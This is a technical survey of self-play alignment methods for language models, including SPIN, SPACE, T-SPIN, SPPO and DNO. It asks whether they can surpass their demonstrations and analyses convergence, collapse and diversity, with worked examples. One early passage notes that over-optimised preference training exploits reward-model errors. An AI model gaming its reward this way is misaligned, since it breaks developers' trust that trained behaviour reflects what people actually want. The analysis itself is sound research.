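# Whether self-play alignment can exceed its human demonstrations or collapses toward them

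## The question, and what it means to exceed the demonstrations

Self-play alignment is a family of methods for training a language model to respond in ways people want. Training runs in rounds, and in each round the model trains against responses from its own earlier versions. These methods usually rely on demonstrations, which are example responses written by people or by a stronger model for the model to imitate. Good demonstrations are expensive, and self-play is meant to improve the model further without more of them.

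The idea comes from programs that play board games. In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that it was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

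Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) applied self-play to language models, to their knowledge for the first time, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They proved that, under certain conditions, training with their method, SPIN, stops only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. SPIN therefore aims to match human examples, whereas self-play in Go produced a program better than every human player. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "imposes a ceiling" on the trained model. It is unclear whether this ceiling applies to self-play in general or only to SPIN's setup, and what happens to rare kinds of response during training.

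### Models as distributions

A language model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one, so the same prompt can yield different responses. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A model with parameters θ therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x, written p_θ(y | x). These probabilities sum to one, so training that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely.

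The demonstrations also come from a distribution, called the target distribution and written p_data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to raise the probability of the demonstrations by minimizing the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over them. With unlimited data, this loss is lowest when p_θ equals p_data.

The standard measure of how far one distribution P is from another, Q, is the KL divergence:

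KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is zero only when the distributions P and Q are equal, and their order matters. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations are of one kind and 10% of another, and a model produces only the common kind. With the demonstrations as P, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to the less common kind. With the model as P, it is log(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Lambert (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT minimises the version with the demonstrations first, so in principle it heavily penalises a model for leaving anything out.

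SFT trains the model to copy every demonstration equally, while preference training also uses judgments about which responses are better. Usually, people compare two responses to a prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the common Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses.

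Pushed too far, this training exploits the reward model's errors, and Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the symptoms. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the model as it stood after SFT. The quantity to maximise becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p_θ‖p_ref)

where the average E runs over the model's own responses. A large β keeps the model near the reference, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Here the trained model comes first in the divergence, so dropping a rare kind of response costs little, as with the 0.11 above.

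### What decides the winner

In each round of self-play, a frozen copy of the current model generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a rule marks winners and losers. Training raises the probability of the winners relative to the losers, and the updated model generates the responses for the next round. Methods differ in many details, but the rule for picking winners most affects what kind of model repeated rounds can produce.

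Self-play from demonstrations always treats the demonstration as better than the model's response, without comparing their quality. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about how commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration says it has no current data and names buses as historically the most popular choice. The model's response gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, cycling and walking, which are probably made up. SPIN counts the demonstration as better, which is sensible in this case. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out that on some prompts the demonstration may be no better than the model's response, or partly worse, and still be counted as better. They group SPIN with two successors, SPACE and T-SPIN, as self-play imitation, separate from methods such as SPPO and INPO, which learn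 from preferences between responses.

In self-play with a judge, the model generates both responses and the judge compares them. The judge may be a person, a preference model trained on people's choices, or the language model itself. Training moves the model toward what the judge prefers, which need not match p_data. The model also learns the judge's mistakes, and often there is no independent way to identify them. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and then asked which poem was better. There is no correct answer to look up, so preference has to stand in for correctness.

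A verifier is an automatic check of correctness, such as a unit test for a program, a proof checker or the rules of a game. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go, which determine who has won even in a position no human has ever reached, so a move can count as good even if no human player would have chosen it. Verifiers exist only for some tasks. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed the research on self-play for language models and found it concentrated in verifiable domains. Creative writing and the generation of scientific hypotheses have no comparable automatic check. The distinction between judges and verifiers is also not sharp, since a set of unit tests that misses a bug will reward a faulty program much as a poor judge would.

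AlphaGo Zero and SPIN thus have little in common beyond their training loop. The ceiling that Chen and colleagues describe comes from the fixed demonstrations, so we would need a separate argument to show whether it also applies to loops in which a judge or a verifier picks the winner.

### Better than what?

A claim that a model exceeds its demonstrations may mean only that it does better after self-play than the same model did after SFT. It may mean that the model's responses are better than the average demonstration. Or it may mean that the model outperforms the best person who supplied demonstrations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give this last and most demanding sense a formal definition. If R is the expected reward over a set of test questions, f₁ to f_k are the demonstrators and f̂ is the trained model, transcendence means that

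R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

A small example shows how the three differ. Ten people answer the same ten questions. On each question, six of them are right, and the other four give four different wrong answers. Individual scores run from 5 to 8, with an average of 6. The hundred answers are the demonstrations. SFT on them is never perfect, so the resulting model scores 5 on average. Further training might then produce any of the following models.

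| Model after further training | Expected score | Beats the SFT model (5)? | Beats the average demonstration (6)? | Beats the best demonstrator (8)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer copy of the ten people | 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Exact copy of the ten people | 6 | Yes | No, equals it | No |
| Copy that leans towards common answers | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always gives the most common answer | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

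According to SPIN's theorem, training ends when the model exactly copies its human demonstrators. The resulting model is better than the SFT model it started from, which is the improvement the title of Chen and colleagues' paper refers to. The title is compatible with their remark about a ceiling, because the ceiling concerns the people the model imitates.

The model in the bottom row has seen only people's answers, yet it beats everyone because it takes a majority vote and people make different errors. If six of the ten people shared a misconception about a question and the other four were right, the vote would always give the wrong answer, while a model that exactly reproduced their mix of answers would still be right four times in ten.

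Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of gain skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. In skill selection, a model answers legal questions as the lawyers among its sources would and cryptography questions as the cryptographers would. In skill generalization, it combines facts from several sources, none of which had all of them. Skill selection makes the phrase "best demonstrator" ambiguous, because a model can beat every demonstrator over a whole test without beating any of them on their own subject.

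The majority vote does not require self-play either. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model favour its most probable outputs more strongly, which moves an exact copy towards the bottom row with no further training. A fair comparison between a self-play model and an SFT model therefore has to use the same sampling settings for both, or at least the best setting for each.

### Three losses called collapse

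The word "collapse" causes even more confusion. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on models trained on model-generated data and found eight definitions of model collapse. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the same curve, on which the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, showed collapse. One group counted any rise in error as collapse, while the other counted only error that grows without limit.

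When people say self-play collapses toward the demonstrations, they may mean that the model converges to p_data, the distribution of the demonstrations, and stays there. Its responses then can't be better on average than the demonstrations, but they are just as varied. A kind of response that makes up 10% of the demonstrations also makes up 10% of the model's output.

Concentrating on the judge's favourite response is different from collapsing toward the demonstrations. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with two possible responses, where 51% of people prefer one and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the more popular response slightly higher. Training that maximises the score alone then produces that response every time, and the preference of nearly half the population disappears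 from the output. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and it can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes.

Sampling error can cause decay even without a judge. Suppose 1% of a model's responses to some prompt are of a rare kind, and the next model trains only on 100 responses drawn from the current one. The chance that the sample contains none of the rare kind is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that fits the sample exactly gives the rare kind no probability, and further rounds of the same procedure cannot bring it back. This is the core of model collapse in the narrower sense, meaning the progressive loss of accuracy and of rare outputs when models train on earlier models' unselected output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists sampling error as a source of the problem, along with a model's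 limited capacity to represent a distribution and its imperfect learning of one.

Measurements over several rounds can help distinguish these processes. Under convergence, the distance from p_data shrinks. Under concentration, it typically grows while the judge's score rises. Under sampling error, it tends to grow with no systematic gain in score. A real training run may mix all of them, which is one reason a single benchmark average is such weak evidence of what the loop is doing.

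### Measuring diversity and minority behaviour

Researchers measure diversity by drawing many responses to one prompt and sorting them into kinds. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier to group functionally equivalent responses, then divides the number of groups by the number of responses. This Distinct Score is easy to interpret but ignores how evenly the responses are spread across groups. For example, ten responses in two groups score 0.2 whether they split nine to one or five to five.

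*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proposes a measure that takes proportions into account. If q_c is the share of correct responses that belong to kind c, diversity is

1 − Σ q_c²

which is the probability that two correct responses drawn at random are of different kinds. The nine-to-one split now scores 0.18 and the even split 0.5. Restricting the count to correct responses keeps nonsense from passing as variety, although it also means that the measure needs some means of checking correctness.

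Neither number measures how much diversity is desirable. That depends on the prompt, since a sum has one right answer but a request for a story can be answered well in many ways. *NoveltyBench* (2025) contains 1,100 prompts that should draw varied answers, and for 100 of them it includes responses from eight human annotators as a baseline.

Minority behaviour needs its own measure, because a model that swaps one rare kind of response for another can keep the same diversity score. The natural measure is the share of the model's responses that show the behaviour, divided by a baseline share. The baseline can be the behaviour's share of the demonstrations or the share of people who prefer it. These may differ widely. Admitting ignorance, for instance, could be rare in the demonstrations yet popular with the people who judge the responses. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the second baseline with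 a case where 70% of people prefer apples and 30% prefer oranges, but a model expresses these preferences as 90% and 10%, which makes the ratio for oranges one third. To compare whole distributions, they use the KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences encoded in the reward model.

A ratio below one is not always a fault. In the ten-question example, the majority vote beats the best demonstrator because it discards the minority's answers, which are all wrong. On a question of taste, the same procedure would discard the views of four people in ten without making the answer more correct.

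## Theory: self-play against fixed demonstrations

SPIN's ceiling comes from a theorem that assumes each round of training reaches its exact optimum. The proof shows what the ceiling depends on. The same algebra gives the size of each round's update, which determines whether training converges to the demonstrations at all.

### From a two-player game to one loss

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game between two players. The opponent is the model from the last round, p_t, which answers every prompt in the demonstration set. The main player tries to tell the demonstrations from these answers. It uses a function f(x, y) that scores a response, high if it looks like a demonstration and low if it looks like the model's own work. In the simplest version, the main player picks the f that maximises

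E[f(x, y) − f(x, y′)]

where y is a demonstration and y′ is the model's response to the same prompt. This gap has no upper limit, since multiplying f by ten multiplies the gap by ten. SPIN therefore minimises the average of ℓ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)) instead, where ℓ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)) is the logistic loss. It falls as the gap grows but flattens out near zero, so ever larger scores gain almost nothing.

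The opponent then looks for a new distribution p whose responses score well under f, and pays a KL penalty for moving away from p_t. It maximises

E[f(x, y)] − λ KL(p‖p_t)

where the average runs over responses from p and λ sets the price of moving. This is the objective of ordinary preference training, with f as the reward and last round's model as the reference. Its solution is

p*(y | x) = p_t(y | x) exp(f(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

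where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, rewrite the objective as λ log Z(x) − λ KL(p‖p*). Only the second term depends on p, and it is best when p equals p*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. SPIN avoids the problem by running the formula backwards. Solving for f gives λ log[p*(y | x)/p_t(y | x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and this constant cancels when the main player subtracts one score from the other. So SPIN restricts the main player to scores of the form λ log[p_θ(y | x)/p_t(y | x)], where p_θ is itself a language model. Once the main player has learned its scores, p_θ is already the opponent's best reply, and the two players need only one network. The whole round comes down to minimising

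L(θ) = E[ℓ(λ log[p_θ(y | x)/p_t(y | x)] − λ log[p_θ(y′ | x)/p_t(y′ | x)])]

This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), with the demonstration as the preferred response. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

At the start of a round, p_θ equals p_t, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a demonstration and halves that of the model's response. With λ = 5, the loss on this pair drops to about 0.001, and further training can barely reduce it. With λ = 0.1, it drops only to 0.63, so the optimum lies much further from p_t.

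### Why the demonstrations are the resting point

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 applies to any decreasing, convex loss ℓ with a negative slope at zero, including the logistic loss. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces p_data exactly.

If p_t already equals p_data, no change to the model can lower the loss. The demonstration y and the model's response y′ then come from the same distribution, so the pair (y, y′) is exactly as likely as (y′, y). If a new model scores s on one ordering, it scores −s on the other, and for a convex ℓ the average of ℓ(s) and ℓ(−s) is at least ℓ(0), the loss of the unchanged model. This half of the result holds for every λ.

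If p_t differs from p_data, the proof compares the current model with p_data itself. For small λ, switching to p_data changes the loss by approximately

λ ℓ′(0) [KL(p_data‖p_t) + KL(p_t‖p_data)]

which is negative, so the current model is not at an optimum. Strictly, this half promises only that some suitable λ exists, and how small it must be may depend on p_t. A sufficiently flexible model removes the restriction, because a small enough step towards p_data lowers the loss at any positive λ.

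SFT has the same optimum as SPIN, and a short calculation of this reference's own shows a closer connection. At the start of a round, the gradient of SPIN's logistic loss is λ/2 times the gradient of the SFT loss. The model's own responses contribute zero on average because probabilities sum to one. SPIN can therefore settle only where the SFT gradient is also zero, even if no parameter setting reproduces p_data. With unlimited data, any advantage of self-play over SFT has to come from the path training takes rather than its endpoint. With limited data, the two may also generalise differently, which neither half of the theorem covers.

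### The size of each step

For the logistic loss, Chen and colleagues also work out where a round ends. Take two responses to the same prompt, A and B. The demonstration is A and the model's response is B with probability p_data(A) p_t(B), and the reverse happens with probability p_data(B) p_t(A). The loss on these pairs is lowest when f(A) − f(B) equals the log of the first probability divided by the second. The best score for a response is therefore log[p_data/p_t], up to a constant, and the opponent's best reply becomes

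p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) [p_data(y | x)/p_t(y | x)]^(1/λ)

where ∝ means equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. This is Theorem 5.4. With λ = 1 the old model cancels and the new one lands on p_data in a single round. A larger λ takes the model part of the way, while a smaller one carries it past the target.

This example is this reference's own calculation from Theorem 5.4. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The log-odds of B are log[p(B)/p(A)], and the model's error is the difference between its log-odds and those of the demonstrations. Each exact round multiplies this error by 1 − 1/λ. The error goes to zero only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires λ > 1/2. In the table, the demonstrations are 90% A and 10% B, and the model starts at 99% A and 1% B.

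| λ | Error multiplier | Share of B after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 55% | 1% | 55% |
| 0.1 | −9 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

In the bottom row, the first round makes B more than 200 million times as likely as A, and the next swings even further back toward A. For λ above 1/2, by contrast, B recovers from any starting share above zero. Unlike a loop that trains only on its own samples, this one gets examples of B from the demonstrations in every round.

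Li and colleagues prove a related result for any number of responses. If λ is at least 1, each exact round reduces KL(p_data‖p_t) to at most (1 − 1/λ) times its previous value, so λ = 2 guarantees that the divergence at least halves. In the example, it falls by more than half in the first round, from 0.144 to 0.047.

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for three rounds and raised it to 5.0 for the fourth, when the model was "close to convergence". Exact updates at 0.1 would have swung the model between extremes, yet its average benchmark score rose every round. The stability must therefore come from solving each round only partly, in which case the optimiser's settings controlled the step size at least as much as λ did. Training made two passes over the data at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less, and it started in a sound direction because the initial gradient is a multiple of the SFT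 gradient.

Overshooting can also let a model temporarily outperform its demonstrations. Suppose B is an error that appears in 10% of the demonstrations, while the model makes it 30% of the time. With λ = 0.8, the multiplier is −0.25, and the model's error rate falls to 7.3%, then rises to 10.8% and settles at 10%. The update exaggerates whatever separates the demonstrations from the model's responses. This helps when the demonstrations contain fewer mistakes, but it would also exaggerate a difference in length or tone that nobody wants increased. At λ = 0.1, the optimum of a round lies far beyond the demonstrations, so a partly solved round could stop on either side of them. The theorem restricts only where the loop can settle, and a run of four partly solved rounds may not have settled.

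### One demonstration per prompt

Both theorems assume that the model class contains p_data, and Theorem 5.4 also assumes that it contains each round's target distribution. Li and colleagues make a similar assumption and acknowledge that it may fail in practice. The link to SFT gives some reassurance, because SPIN can stop changing the model only where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce KL(p_data‖p_θ). This divergence is high when the model gives too little probability to responses that are common in the data. A model that can't match p_data should therefore tend to spread its probability too widely rather than drop a kind of response altogether.

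The assumption of unlimited data is harder to defend. SPIN's training set had 50,000 prompts with one demonstration each, and the model generated one response per prompt in each round. In this data, p_data puts all its probability for each prompt on a single response. If we take that distribution literally, the resting point is a model that repeats the demonstration it saw, with no diversity.

Generalisation between prompts preserves diversity. Imagine ten similar prompts, nine with a demonstration of type A and one with a demonstration of type B. A network could memorise them and always answer nine prompts with A and one with B. It could also treat the prompts as interchangeable and answer each with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The memorising network fits the training data better, but only the second network has learned to give both types of answer to the same prompt. Which one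 results from training depends on the network, its size and how long training lasts. The theorems don't cover these factors, so they can't guarantee that a behaviour found in 10% of demonstrations will appear in 10% of responses to a new prompt.

With a single pair, the loss also doesn't fix the probability of either response. It depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can reduce it by making both responses less probable, as long as the model's response loses probability faster. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in SPIN's first round, where the scores of demonstrations and generated responses both fell while the gap between them widened. The problem disappears when the loss is averaged over the full distributions, because the comparison then includes every possible response.

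### Does the loss go flat at the target?

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that SPIN becomes unstable as training succeeds, because the model's responses come to resemble the demonstrations. Once y′ is identical to y, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is log 2 for any model. Every model is then optimal, so the loss no longer constrains training. The SPACE paper, which has the same lead author, makes the same argument.

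For an identical pair the algebra is right. But a model that matches the demonstrations has the same distribution of responses, which does not make each response the same. With 90% A and 10% B on both sides, two independent draws differ 18% of the time, in 9% of cases with A as the demonstration and in 9% with B. If a new model shifts the score difference by s, the average loss is

0.82 log 2 + 0.09 [ℓ(s) + ℓ(−s)]

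For the logistic loss, this has a single minimum at s = 0, so the target is the only optimum. The claim would hold for a linear loss, ℓ(s) = −s, because s then cancels. It also holds for the SPIN formula that Wang and colleagues give in the SPACE paper, which subtracts the loss on the model's response from the loss on the demonstration. Chen and colleagues' published loss instead applies ℓ after taking the difference, which makes the target a genuine minimum.

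A weaker version of the argument holds. At λ = 0.1, moving B from 10% to 50% raises the average loss by only about 0.001, so the minimum is shallow and chance can shift it. Among 1,000 pairs, about 180 will pair an A with a B, and chance could easily split those 95 to 85 in favour of A. Minimising the loss exactly on that sample would cut B's share from 10% to 3.5% at λ = 0.1, but only to 9.8% at λ = 5. A small λ therefore amplifies sampling noise, and this may be a better explanation than a flat loss for the late instability that both papers report. It would also make it sensible to raise λ in the last round, as Chen and colleagues did.

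### Changing the loss, the score or the opponent

SPACE replaces the comparison of pairs with a separate judgment on each response. It adapts noise-contrastive estimation, an established way to learn a distribution by training a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise. Here the noise is the model's own output. With r(y) = log[p_θ(y | x)/p_t(y | x)] and equal numbers of real and generated responses, SPACE minimises

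E[ℓ(r(y)) + ℓ(−r(y′))]

The best classifier has r = log[p_data/p_t], which makes p_θ equal to p_data. One exact round therefore reaches the target from any starting point, as SPIN does with λ = 1. Wang and colleagues prove this and also that a model at the target stays there. They present the second property as an advantage over SPIN, although Theorem 5.2 already gives SPIN the same guarantee. SPACE's advantage appears when data is limited. If a demonstration becomes less probable, its own term in the loss rises, so training can't lower the probability of both responses without a penalty. When the two responses are identical, the loss also keeps the model in place, since ℓ(r) + ℓ(−r) is lowest at r = 0.

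T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, adds a third response, y₀, from the model before self-play, and trains the current model to prefer y′ to y₀ as well as y to y′. It also scores a response by its log-probability alone, without dividing by p_t. Wang and colleagues object that SPIN can give the higher score to the less likely of two responses, which they found for nearly half of their training samples. In the two-response example, however, this mismatch is part of how a minority response recovers. When B rises from 1% to 3.2%, it gets the higher score, although A is still about thirty times as likely.

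Dropping p_t from the score moves the resting point. With T-SPIN's default weights the loss is

E[ℓ(log p_θ(y | x) − log p_θ(y′ | x)) + 0.1 ℓ(log p_θ(y′ | x) − log p_θ(y₀ | x))]

If the model already matches the demonstrations, the first term is lowest when every response has the same probability. In the two-response example, with an initial model that gives B a probability of 1%, exact minimisation moves B from the correct 10% to 52%, again calculated from the published loss. Exact T-SPIN updates would therefore not stay at p_data, and the steady results Wang and colleagues report must depend on stopping each round early, much as SPIN's do at λ = 0.1.

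Another proposal leaves SPIN's loss alone and changes its reference and its opponent. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, noticed that SPIN's official code differs from the published algorithm: it takes the losing responses in equal parts from the last two models. Their own method, α-SPIN, extends this idea to longer histories, up to an average over all earlier models. It also adds a KL penalty for leaving the base model, the one from which self-play began. They show that this penalty amounts to replacing the reference p_t with a distribution proportional to

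p_t^α p_base^(1−α)

where α lies between 0 and 1.

The same algebra as before gives the effect of each change under exact updates. Mixing the last two models leaves p_data as the resting point, but near that point the loop still settles only if λ is above 1/2. The pull towards the base model moves the resting point, leaving a fraction (1 − α)/(1 − α + 1/λ) of the base model's error in log-odds. With α = 1/2 and λ = 1, a third of the error remains, and B comes to rest at 4.8% instead of 10%. With the pull, the loop settles only if λ exceeds 1/(1 + α), which is a stricter condition than before. Alami and colleagues want the model to keep the good qualities of its base, but the model also continues to under-represent, to a lesser degree, whatever the base model under-represents.

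### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues place SPIN in a wider family, adversarial imitation learning. In this approach, which researchers developed mainly for control tasks such as robotics, one player learns a reward that tells an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the other changes the learner to earn more of that reward. With demonstrations as the expert, the game is

max over r, min over p: σ(E_data[r(x, y)] − E_p[r(x, y)]) − ψ(r)

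The reward r plays the same role as f in SPIN. The link function σ sets how much a given gap adds to the reward player's objective, and the regulariser ψ penalises extreme rewards. If the link is linear and the reward player plays optimally, the model minimises a statistical distance from p_data, and ψ determines which distance.

| Method | Link σ(t) | Restriction on the reward | Distance from p_data |
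|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with the logistic loss | −log(1 + e^(−t)) | A cap, which may be arbitrarily high | KL divergence |
| SPIN with a linear loss | t | A cap, which may be arbitrarily high | Total variation |
| SPIF, Li and colleagues' own method | t | A penalty on the squared reward | Mixed chi-squared divergence |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so a 90/10 split and a 99/1 split are 0.09 apart. The KL entry in the table is derived differently from the other two because the game applies the link to the average gap, whereas SPIN applies the logistic loss to each pair and then averages. Li and colleagues derive the KL result from Theorem 5.4 and their own result on exact rounds, which requires λ of at least 1. SPIN's first three rounds use a λ of 0.1, so the KL result does not cover them.

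SPIF's regulariser is (c/2)(E_data[r²] + E_p[r²]), where c is a constant. The best reward is then

r(x, y) = (1/c) (p_data − p)/(p_data + p)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. SPIN's best score, log[p_data/p], has no such limit. If 10% of demonstrations are of type B and the model produces B one time in a million, SPIN's score for B is 11.5, while SPIF's with c = 2 stays just under 0.5. Bounded rewards prevent a few badly matched responses from dominating training. They also limit the force that pulls a nearly lost kind of response back, since a share of one in a thousand earns almost the same reward as one in a million. Both rewards vanish only at p_data, so the resting point is the same.

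A bounded reward does not by itself keep the model's steps small. Li and colleagues set the penalty λ, which they write as β, to 0.001. A reward of 0.5 then permits a change of 0.5/0.001 = 500 in a response's log-probability. Their training loss also penalises the squared log-ratio between the new and old models. With their settings, minimising the full loss one response at a time lowers the limit to about 1. On this calculation, the extra penalty stabilises training much more than the bounded reward does.

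For games with a linear link and rewards between −R and R, Li and colleagues also prove a rate of convergence. They measure progress by the duality gap. Write J(p, r) for E_data[r] − E_p[r], and let p̄ and r̄ be the averages of the models and rewards over K rounds. The gap is

max over r of J(p̄, r) − min over p of J(p, r̄)

The first part measures how well the best possible reward can still tell the average model from the demonstrations. The second measures how far a new model could exploit the average reward. The gap is zero at an equilibrium, and Li and colleagues show that it is at most of order

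(D + B) R² / √K

where D is the largest KL divergence from p_data to any model in the class and B measures the spread of the possible rewards. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds, while published runs of these methods have between three and six. D is also infinite if the class contains a model that gives some demonstration zero probability. The bound is thus better evidence that the game has the right destination than that a real run gets close to it.

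Li and colleagues point out that the bound tightens when R is small, and take this as an argument for SPIF. Part of this tightening comes only from the scale of the rewards, because the gap is measured in reward. Halving every reward halves the gap even if the models stay just as far from the demonstrations. After correcting for scale, the bound on the distance from p_data shrinks in proportion to R rather than R².

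The result applies to the average iterate, p̄, which is equivalent to picking one of the K models at random for each response, but developers deploy the last model. If B's share alternated between 0% and 20%, the average iterate would have the correct 10%, but each model would produce B either never or twice as often as it should. Li and colleagues say that a guarantee for the last iterate would need stronger assumptions, and leave it to future work. For SPIN's logistic loss, exact updates with λ above 1/2 do bring the last model to p_data in the two-response example, but no such guarantee covers actual training, where each round is only partly solved.

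Li and colleagues conclude that imitation puts a "capacity ceiling" on these methods. They extend the argument to self-play with a judge, where the target is the judge's preferences. This kind of self-play can't improve forever either, but its ceiling may differ from the one the demonstrations set.

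## Theory: self-play with a preference judge

When a judge decides which response wins, the demonstrations no longer appear in the training loss. Self-play then has a different equilibrium, which game theory describes.

### The preference game

Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and a judge compares the answers. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret it as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The first copy's payoff is P(y ≻ y′) and the second's is 1 − P(y ≻ y′). The payoffs always sum to one, so each copy can gain only at the other's expense. If the copies draw their responses from distributions p and q, the first wins with probability

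P(p ≻ q) = Σ p(y) q(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a distribution p* that wins at least half the time against every q. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, although it may be a mixture of several responses.

Ordinary preference training gives each response a score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A also scores above C. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, even if each person has a consistent ranking. The game can handle such cycles because it uses only the pairwise probabilities.

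In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved that one model is enough for the two-player game. Suppose two identical copies of a model follow the same learning rule. The game is symmetric, so both get the same feedback, make the same update and remain identical in every later round. A single model that plays against itself goes through the same sequence of updates. Swamy and colleagues call the game's equilibrium a minimax winner, a term from voting theory.

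In the simplest example, a prompt has two possible responses, and 60% of people prefer A to B. The only equilibrium is a model that always answers A, because it beats any model that sometimes answers B. Its advantage can be small. It wins 55% of comparisons against a model that gives each response half the time.

### Raising each response by its win rate

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, builds on an update that game theorists call multiplicative weights. Let w_t(y) be the win rate of response y against the current model, meaning the average of P(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ from p_t. The update is

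p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) exp(η w_t(y))

where η is the step size. SPIN's exact update has the same form, with a learned score in place of the win rate and 1/λ in place of η. But a win rate always lies between 0 and 1, so a single round can't change the log-odds between two responses by more than η.

In the 60/40 example, A's win rate is 0.1 above B's whatever the current mix. With η = 1, the log-odds of A therefore grow by 0.1 per round. A model that starts at 50/50 gives answer A 57% of the time after three rounds and 99.3% after fifty.

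Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap for the average of T models shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the step size does too. The duality gap here is the difference between the best win rate any opponent can achieve against a model and that model's own worst win rate. Swamy and colleagues show that the gap shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/T, when one response clearly beats all the others. Neither result covers the last model. In the 60/40 example, the last model is ahead of the average of the first fifty models, which answers A only 86% of the time.

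SPPO can't average over every possible response, so it samples several for each prompt and has the judge compare them with one another to estimate each win rate ŵ. It then fits log[p_θ(y)/p_t(y)] to η(ŵ(y) − 1/2) by least squares. The 1/2 replaces the normalising constant, which is reasonable for small steps because a model's average win rate against itself is always 1/2. SPPO therefore sets a separate target for every response, and its loss, unlike SPIN's, penalises making a winning response less probable.

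Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, fits the difference between two responses' win rates instead. The normalising constant then cancels, and the responses can come from any source, including a stronger teacher model. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact round satisfies

P(p_{t+1} ≻ p_t) ≥ 1/2 + (1/η) KL(p_{t+1}‖p_t)

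In the proof, the new model maximises its win rate against the old one, minus a KL penalty for moving away from it. Leaving the model unchanged would give a value of exactly 1/2, so the maximum is at least 1/2.

This guarantee compares each model only with its predecessor, not with the demonstrations or the teacher, and it applies only to the exact update. In practice, DNO trains with the DPO loss on pairs that the judge rates far apart. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They point out that this practical version uses finite samples, approximate ratings and pairs from earlier rounds, and so "does not inherit these guarantees".

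### When majorities form a cycle

Munos and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of people. One group prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and the last prefers C to A. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs, so it chooses at random. A therefore gets two thirds of the votes against B, all of the first group's and half of everyone else's. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. The equilibrium policy gives each response one third of the time.

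No set of scores can represent this cycle. Suppose the group that prefers C to A shrinks to 30.3% of the population, while the other two grow to 34.8% each. A reward model then gives A a slightly higher score than the others, and a model trained to maximise the score always answers A. The equilibrium barely moves, to 34.8% A, 30.3% B and 34.8% C.

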